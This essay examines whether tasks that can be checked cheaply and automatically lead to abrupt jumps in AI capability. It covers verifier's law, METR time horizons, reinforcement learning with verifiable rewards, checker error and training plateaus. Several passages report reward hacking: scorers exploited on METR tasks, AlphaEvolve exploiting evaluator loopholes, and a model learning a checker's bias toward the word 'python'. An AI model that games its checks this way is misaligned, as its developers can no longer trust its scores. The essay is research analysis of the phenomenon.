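# Does Cheap Automatic Verification Predict Abrupt Jumps in AI Capability?

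## What counts as cheap verification, and what counts as an abrupt jump?

Verification means checking whether a proposed solution is right. Machines can do this for some work. A chess program can detect checkmate, and a grading script can compare a thousand answers with an answer key in under a second. Other work needs human judges, who may take hours or years and still disagree. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because developers now train many models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This requires some way to tell success from failure. Some prominent AI researchers expect AI to improve fastest where success is easiest to check. Whether AI also improves more abruptly there, in leaps that earlier progress gave no reason to expect, is a separate question. The answer affects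 how much warning people would have before AI systems reach a given ability.

### Verifiers, good and bad

A verifier is a procedure that checks, without a human, whether or how well a proposed solution succeeds. A short program can apply the rules of chess or Go to determine who won a finished game, but the rules don't determine whether the thirtieth move was good. An answer key checks only final answers, so a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning passes. Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch errors only on inputs that somebody thought to include. Lean, a proof checker, takes a proof that a mathematician or a model has written in a formal language and confirms mechanically that each step follows. This is about as strict as checking gets, though a person still has to make sure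 that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and accuracy is only part of what makes an essay good. He also gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Someone could propose it in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A business strategy is even harder to verify, because a company usually gets one attempt, in a market that will not return to its starting point, and its profits depend on many things besides the strategy.

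Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in the sense that matters for training:

- Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to the same problem, beyond passing or failing them.

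His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives the puzzle of packing eleven unit hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon as an example of a task with all five properties.

"Proportional" is imprecise here, since Wei gives no unit for verifiability. His main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, so it cannot show that AI improves more slowly on them.

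Verifier's law also covers only "solvable" tasks. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. Being easy to check does not make a problem tractable, and a defender of verifier's law can always respond to a failure by saying the task was never solvable.

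In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view by asking what a model can practise. He says the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Efficiency overlaps with Wei's speed and scale. Karpathy adds resettability, which explains some of the difficulty with business strategy, because a company could not run the same year again even if it had a perfect measure of profit. Karpathy writes that verifiable tasks "progress rapidly", possibly past the level of top experts, while creative and strategic ones lag.

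Tasks fall along a scale of how easy they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Sudoku is slow to solve and trivial to check, but Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition answer is trivial, and with tests that have ample coverage, nobody needs to read each new program line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only with some answers. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones helps, but the checker still has to search for an obscure name. "Cheap" therefore means that each additional check takes little work once the preparation is done, though the preparation itself may take a lot.

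Automatic scoring can also go wrong. When the AI evaluation nonprofit METR revised its main set of software tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 and altered 53. All of these tasks were scored automatically, but they generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring code or openings for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the scorer was meant to measure (METR, 2026). Cheap automatic verification, in the full sense, needs a check that is automatic, fast, repeatable at scale and closely tied to real success, and the last requirement is the easiest to get wrong.

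### Measuring a jump

Calling progress "abrupt" requires some idea of what would have been unsurprising. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which a research group wrote for its study of past technologies, provides one by measuring jumps in years of earlier progress. In its simplest form:

discontinuity in years = (observed value − predicted value) ÷ progress per year

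Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The trend would put it at 610 today. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, which at 2 units a year is a discontinuity of 95 years. The expected value keeps rising even when the metric doesn't, so a metric that stays flat for a century and then gains exactly a century's expected progress has no discontinuity. This rule is sensible for AI because new abilities arrive in separate model releases, and a release after a long gap should be well above the previous one.

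Many AI trends are exponential, multiplying by a constant factor each year instead of adding a constant amount. The same formula then applies to logarithms:

discontinuity in years = log(observed ÷ predicted) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The best-known exponential trend of this kind is in the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

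probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model should complete a task of length h half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days.

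The figure is based on how long people take to do the tasks, not how long a model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to those of a freelancer on the first day than to those of an experienced employee.

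Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 2 hours for a new model, but its actual horizon is 8 hours. That is four times the prediction, or two doublings, so at seven months per doubling the jump is 14 months. The formula gives the same result, because doubling every seven months means growing about 3.28-fold a year, and log 4 ÷ log 3.28 is 1.17 years, or 14 months.

Fourteen months is far less than the ten years at which AI Impacts starts to count a discontinuity, and the hundred it requires for a "large" one. The figure is small because the trend is so steep. In a metric that grows 2% a year, the same fourfold jump would be worth 70 years. With a seven-month doubling time, a model's horizon would have to be about 145,000 times the predicted value to be ten years ahead. A ten-year threshold would therefore exclude almost anything that could happen on this chart. For AI, a jump of a year or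 two is worth recording, as long as readers don't mistake it for a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

Small jumps, however, are harder to distinguish from error. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, so the uncertainty about a single model is as large as the whole jump in the example. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, that shift equals more than eight months of progress. An error that affected every model equally would not change how a model compares with the trend, but an error that grew with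 task length would, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

The time-horizon scale can also make steady progress look abrupt. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and a modest improvement within the easier range could look like a jump. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, and this evidence suggests that few single time-horizon measurements could meet that standard.

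### Fast, faster and sudden

Headlines tend to describe three different patterns of progress in the same way. The table gives an invented time horizon, in hours, for each. With fast steady growth, the horizon doubles every four and two-thirds months. With a change in growth rate, it doubles every seven months until month 14 and every three and a half months after that. With a one-off jump, it doubles every seven months throughout, but also suddenly quadruples at month 14.

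| Month | Fast steady growth | Change in growth rate | One-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 21 | 23 | 16 | 32 |
| 28 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

All three patterns begin and end in the same place, but only the one-off jump contains a discontinuity, and only the change in growth rate leaves the trend permanently steeper. Gaps in the data make the patterns harder to tell apart. If the month 21 reading were missing from the middle pattern, the month 28 reading would be four times what the old trend predicted, and the formula would score it as a 14-month discontinuity although no leap took place. AI Impacts also guards against the opposite mistake, reading a jump as a faster trend, by declaring a new trend only after two surprising points in a row.

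The actual time-horizon record so far looks mostly like a change in growth rate. METR's January estimates of the doubling time are 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that very fast gains on easily verified programming were plausible for 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. That August, he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without "any very large jumps". In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks of about a human work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling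 roughly every 3.6 months.

Other records are less clear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and argued that a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the same points quite well. This is one person's reading of a chart with very large error bars, but there are too few points to decide between the two accounts.

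### Two claims and what would count against them

The speed claim is that AI improves faster in domains with cheap automatic verification than in domains that need human judgment. The abruptness claim is that progress in the checkable domains has more or larger discontinuities, measured against each domain's own earlier trend. Either could be true without the other. Verifier's law is about how easily AI can be trained to do a task, so it supports only the speed claim. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a summary of his Stanford talk, Wei himself argued that rates of improvement vary wildly by task and that there will be no single "fast takeoff", meaning a rapid move from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

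The speed claim would be supported if the gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on judgment-heavy work widened on comparable measures. A steady gap would count against the claim, so it is not enough to show that AI is worse at judgment-heavy work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, those with more of the complications of real work, but that performance on messier and cleaner tasks rose at similar rates. This result does not settle whether the claim is true, because every one of those tasks had an automatic scorer.

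Comparable measures are scarce because work that can't be checked automatically is also hard to score. For the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful, though performance had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. That is progress, but two ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

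The strongest evidence against the abruptness claim would be steep but smooth records in games, mathematics and programming, including ones that speed up without a break. Jumps that disappear after adding missing data points or switching to a fairer scale would also count against it. So would jumps that are just as common in domains without a checker, but that comparison is biased because automatic checkers produce long series of numbers and human judgment mostly doesn't. AI Impacts had to leave out many suggested cases because its researchers found no usable data. A simple count will find more jumps where the records are better, so the useful figure is the share of well-measured trends that contain one.

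## How does a cheap verifier help an AI improve?

A verifier is useful both during training and afterward. During training, developers can have a model attempt thousands of problems with known answers and use the scores to adjust it, hoping it will do better on problems it hasn't seen. Later, given a single problem that a machine can check, the model can keep proposing solutions until one passes, without further training. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim separates these two uses and points out that the first often depends on information, such as an answer key, that nobody has for a new problem.

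### Learning from scored attempts

Researchers call the first use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

1. The model writes several independent attempts at the same problem.
2. The checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
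4. It adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely.

The third step gives each attempt a number, its advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. Because the score covers the whole attempt, training also reinforces a mistaken step in a successful attempt as much as the good steps around it.

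If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores on such a problem contribute nothing to the update, which is one reason learning may stall and then surge.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known early recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a language model that had learned only to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with no worked solutions at this stage. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, or about 5.3 million scored attempts over 10,400 steps. One rule compared final answers with the answer key, a compiler ran programs against tests, and a second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in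 the required format. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition with numerical answers, the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that rise was a visible jump at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

Later recipes keep this loop but change the details. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one variant that drops the division by the standard deviation and another that discards groups in which every attempt got the same score. Batches can also be much larger. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a university study, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, which comes to about 1.6 million attempts in 200 steps.

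The range of tasks has changed more. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports separate training runs for software, tool use, instruction following, charts and documents. Training on tool use raised the pass rate on one test from 14.8% to 27.5%. Training on documents added 13.8 points on a test that graders mark against rubrics, written lists of what a good answer must contain. The gain on one hard programming test was 4.7 points, with an error range that included zero. These results show that developers now apply the method well beyond answer keys and unit tests, though the tests differ too much to show which kind of work improves faster.

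### Trying again on a single problem

The second use of a verifier relies on persistence. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt and makes n independent attempts, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of being correct, the chance that at least one of n = 1000 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 3000 attempts, it rises to 95%. The checker makes this practical because, at one second per check, it can test a thousand attempts in 17 minutes. Without it, a person would have to read through the attempts to find any correct answer.

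The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt and, when applied to a set of problems, for every problem. A model that always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 0.001, but it solves no more problems with a thousand attempts at each than with one. Real models fall between these two cases. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an experiment with 10,000 attempts per problem, models solved many mathematics problems only rarely.

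Starting afresh each time also throws away information. A model can use a failed test or a low score to work out what to repair, so most practical systems generate a solution, check it, revise it and check again. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that does this with computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs. In each round it picks some of the better ones, a language model writes altered versions, the evaluator scores them, and AlphaEvolve adds the best to the collection for use in later rounds.

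*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a puzzle in which the goal is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four lines. The score is the number of lines, less a penalty for any forbidden loops. An ordinary search would start with a random network and add or remove one line at a time. AlphaEvolve usually has the language model write search programs instead. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best network it finds. One slow and expensive call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick checks. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions.

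On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's changes to a neural network raised the share of workable solutions it found to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%. Companies naturally announce their successes, but Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, also published their failures on a list of 67 problems. They judged the system good at finding constructions within reach of known ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

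Beating the published record on one of these problems took a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

Small choices in how the score is defined matter a great deal. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of how many touched, because it reflected how close the others were to touching. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator. For instance, when the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points, some solutions met the condition there but failed it in between. Wei notes that such a system may "overfit" to its one problem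 without harm, because nobody needs the solution to work elsewhere, but the point holds only if the evaluator is correct.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Repeated attempts find a checker's mistakes as well as right answers. Let f be the rate at which wrong answers pass, and suppose that right answers always pass. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, each with a probability p = 0.001 of being right, and the checker accepts all 100 right answers. If it also accepts a fraction f = 0.01 of the wrong answers, about 999 of them pass, and only 9% of the accepted answers are right. If f = 0.0001, about 10 wrong answers pass, and 91% of the accepted answers are right. About half are right when f equals p. Harder problems therefore need a stricter checker. One that accepts 1% of wrong answers is fine for a task that the model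 usually gets right, but if the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more computing power can't fix the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this with programming tasks, using a short set of tests as the checker and a longer set to find which programs really worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the short set but failed the longer one. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When faulty programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The models tested are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

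Rejecting right answers does less damage here, since a few more attempts make up for it. Gupta and Joshi report measurements of both kinds of error on one set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With the language model as judge, if p were 0.001, about 0.3% of accepted answers would be right. Unit tests also let errors through. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from a well-known software benchmark, a program that searched for weaknesses found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests. Even a proof checker depends on a sound formal statement, and an audit of five proof benchmarks found thousands of defects, including statements that were trivially true.

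Training can tolerate much more checker error than search can, at least when the errors are random. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on J, the share of right attempts the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. The model improves if J is positive, though more slowly when J is small. It learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. The checker with f = 0.01 has a J of 0.99, so it would hardly slow training, even though 91% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Nobody has to rely on those answers during training, which only requires that right attempts earn rewards more often than wrong ones.

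Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and the model's score still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct verdicts. A different model collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the theory doesn't predict. Errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous because the model can learn the pattern, which is a form of reward hacking. One model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" ended with 0.6% real accuracy instead of 85.6%.

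### Demonstrations and human ratings

Developers have two older ways to train a model after it has learned to predict text. They can have it imitate worked solutions, or they can collect ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the second method, in which people say which of two answers they prefer and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new answers.

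A demonstration takes as long as an expert needs to solve the problem. A rating takes as long as reading and comparing two answers, which may not be much less for hard mathematics. Kim observes that checking a competition problem without the answer is almost as hard as solving it. An automatic check takes a moment of computing. If people had judged DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts at one minute each, the work would have taken about 89,000 hours, or 44 years for one person working full time. DeepSeek did use preference ratings for general helpfulness, but only for 66,000 pairs of answers, which one of its own earlier models rated.

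A model trained by imitation tends to stop improving once it matches whoever wrote the demonstrations. Imitation can also damage other abilities. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model's average score on eight other tests fell from 49.4 to 24.1 after it imitated solutions to a set of logic problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found losses of 4 to 8 points on general tests after imitation and almost none after reinforcement learning, although Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could cause forgetting too.

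Ratings stop helping for a different reason. The reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained hard against it learns to exploit its errors. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because it had seen reward hacking when it used them for longer.

Automatic checking stops helping on problems that the model never solves, and demonstrations become useful again there. Cai and colleagues looked for problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 20 of a teacher model's worked solutions to such problems, then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

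### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

That last figure bears on a long-running dispute about whether reinforcement learning with a verifier gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should solve more problems than the original with one attempt, and the original should catch up as k grows. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, and with hundreds of attempts the original models solved more problems than the trained ones.

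*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models their developers started from. Most of the gains came from finishing before the length limit or from being right more often after finishing. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had initially solved, just 3.5% remained in that category after further attempts or a close reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after brief training. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

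The changes can be surprisingly small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They had the original model write the answers again, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next words or word fragments, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Yang also cites earlier experiments in which rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced much of the benefit, which would be odd if the rewards were teaching new mathematics. That result may not generalize, since *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* reports no gain from random rewards with the same model and data.

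Much of the evidence for new abilities comes from tasks with many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that use tools over several rounds and found that the trained model's lead over the original widened as the number of attempts grew. *KARL* (2026) reports a search agent that did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. In a related run, 37.2% of the questions that the original had failed sixteen times became at least partly solvable. However, sixteen failures are weak evidence that the original could not solve a question, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all sixteen about 85% of the time. The original may therefore have been able to solve many of those questions.

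Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem and found that training could either lower or raise the share of problems solved. In mathematics, it usually lowered that share while raising accuracy on the first attempt. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, one model's share rose from 34% to 51% after training. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that was missing from 16 attempts by the original. They explain this as a shift of probability toward valid approaches that the original used very rarely, which doesn't require training to create new ones.

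The two sides are closer than they look, because the success rates of a task's steps multiply. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time, although it could already do every step. With thirty steps, the original model's chance is about one in a billion and the trained model's is 4%, so the original would seem incapable of the task after any realistic number of retries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for a mechanism of this kind, in which training on solvable parts builds chains of reasoning that the original lacked. This would also explain why the gains look like new abilities in long tasks with tools but like better reliability in short mathematics problems. These experiments all used open models,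 mostly small ones, so they don't show how much a leading developer gains from far longer training.

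## Should a verifier make progress jump, or smooth it out?

When every attempt at a problem fails, a pass-or-fail checker provides no signal for training to learn from. Performance on a skill trained this way might therefore stay near zero for a long time and then improve very quickly. But a checker that is easy to run also lets many people find, confirm and publish small improvements, which should make progress look smooth. Both effects can occur at once, because averaging over many skills can hide jumps in single ones.

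### A toy model of pass-or-fail training

Imagine a model with a single skill, which succeeds with probability p. This toy model leaves out almost everything about real training, but it shows where a jump could come from. One adjustable number, θ, controls the skill through p = σ(θ), with the same σ as in the time-horizon curve. Training moves θ in the direction that raises the expected score, at a speed equal to the slope. With pass-or-fail scoring, the expected score is p and its slope is p(1 − p). Converting the movement of θ into a change in p brings in the same factor again:

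dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

If the model learns from correct demonstrations instead, training raises log p, and the result is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

The two differ by a factor of p because a model learning from its own attempts must first produce a right answer, while a demonstration always supplies one.

Many real training methods fall in between. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms each maximize an increasing function of p. For the method in DeepSeek's recipe, which divides by the group's standard deviation, the function is close to the arcsine of √p. In the toy model, that gives dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^1.5. The table shows how many time units each stage takes. Each method has its own natural step size, so the pattern down a column matters more than comparisons across a row.

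| Rise in success rate | Plain pass-or-fail | Pass-or-fail, divided by standard deviation | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 11 | 13 |

With plain pass-or-fail training, a model takes 97% of the training time to reach a 10% success rate. If a developer stopped after 905 units, the model would succeed 1% of the time, but 13% more training would take it to 90%.

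A developer could also keep sampling until the model has produced enough right answers, then train only on those. Davis and Recht show that this maximizes log p, just as demonstrations do, so the slow start disappears if time is measured in updates. It returns if time is measured in attempts, because at p = 0.001 each right answer takes about a thousand attempts to find, and the figures are again 905, 95 and 27. The delay comes from the scarcity of right answers, so changing the formula for using them can't remove it.

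The middle column also assumes very large groups of attempts. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, which it needs in order to teach anything:

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

When p is small, this is roughly G × p. In groups of 64, about 94% contain no success at p = 0.001 and so provide no training signal. That share falls to 53% at p = 0.01 and about 0.1% at p = 0.1. The formula is symmetric, so the signal also fades once almost every attempt succeeds. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that developers can easily mistake the resulting flat curve for a model that has finished learning.

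### Plateaus and jumps in real training runs

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a clear jump of this kind. They wrote new puzzles based on the mechanics of an old computer game about sorting robots, and used a programming language of their own so that no model could have seen the solutions. A small model failed every test puzzle in 128 attempts each, and pass-or-fail training brought no improvement. They then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed. This raised its success rate above zero but soon stopped helping, so they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

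Evidence from ordinary mathematics problems is weaker. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard problems often flip abruptly from unsolved to solved during training. But the paper counts a problem as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, so a problem whose success rate rises slowly from 0.5% to 2% can appear to flip. Many problems also flipped back. In one comparison, an average of 120 training problems became solved while 116 became unsolved, which suggests that luck accounts for many of the flips.

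Whether a training run stalls may depend on the mix of problems. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed tasks in which a model can already do each step but has to learn to combine them. They proved that if problems get longer in small increments, progress on one length helps the model learn the next. If the gaps in length are large, training alternates between long plateaus and rapid rises. In *The RL Perceptron* (2023), an earlier study of a much simpler learner, rare rewards also produced a plateau and then a jump, and longer tasks made the plateau longer.

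Huang and colleagues tested their theory by training language models to multiply. A small model trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps, but on five-digit numbers alone it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned them in order, and accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the one before. When the gaps between lengths were larger, accuracy on the next length stalled for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero throughout. Even with small gaps, the theory predicts that the model goes quickly from rare success to mastery on each length. Overall progress is smooth because these rises follow one another closely.

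Developers can shorten plateaus by scoring more than the final result. *RLVP* (2026) describes adding a small bonus for running tests and a penalty for destructive commands, so that attempts can earn different scores even when all of them fail. Zhu and colleagues ranked failed attempts by the model's uncertainty near the beginning, which was a sign that it might soon solve the problem. Using this ranking in training raised the share of one year's AIME problems solved within 256 attempts by 10 percentage points. The argument for jumps is therefore strongest for checkers that only pass or fail an answer, and weaker for those with Wei's fifth property, a score that ranks solutions.

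### Long tasks and self-correction

Because the success rates of a task's steps multiply, gradual improvement at each step can also look like sudden success on a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if each step succeeds with probability p and any error is fatal:

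H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If s is one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. On a 100-step task, that improvement raises the success rate from 37% to 90%, which would look like a jump to someone who tracked only that task. But if the error rate halves at regular intervals, H doubles at regular intervals. This is the steady exponential growth that METR's chart first showed, so long tasks alone don't produce a discontinuity in H.

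Real errors are less regular than this. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he instead accepts evidence that the failure rate falls during a task, which makes sudden jumps less likely. With a constant failure rate, an agent would complete a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon about 0.1% of the time. On the newer curve, it would do so about 6% of the time, so its success rate on that task has less room to rise as its horizon grows.

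Other experiments suggest that progress could jump. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), agents in three simulated environments went from reliable work to near-total failure within a narrow range of difficulty, and changing the model moved this boundary. If a new model's boundary moved past a given task, the model would seem to master it suddenly. But these experiments varied the difficulty of the task, so they don't show how quickly the boundary would move from one model to the next.

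Self-correction could have a larger effect. In another toy model, an agent makes one error every 100 steps on average and repairs errors at a fixed rate. If it can repair only one every 200 steps, about 50 errors will build up over 10,000 steps. If it can repair one every 50 steps, the average backlog settles at one error, however long the agent runs. The agent would then be free of errors about half the time, so its 50% time horizon would be infinite. If its ability to repair errors improved smoothly, the horizon would shoot up as the repair rate approached one every 50 steps.

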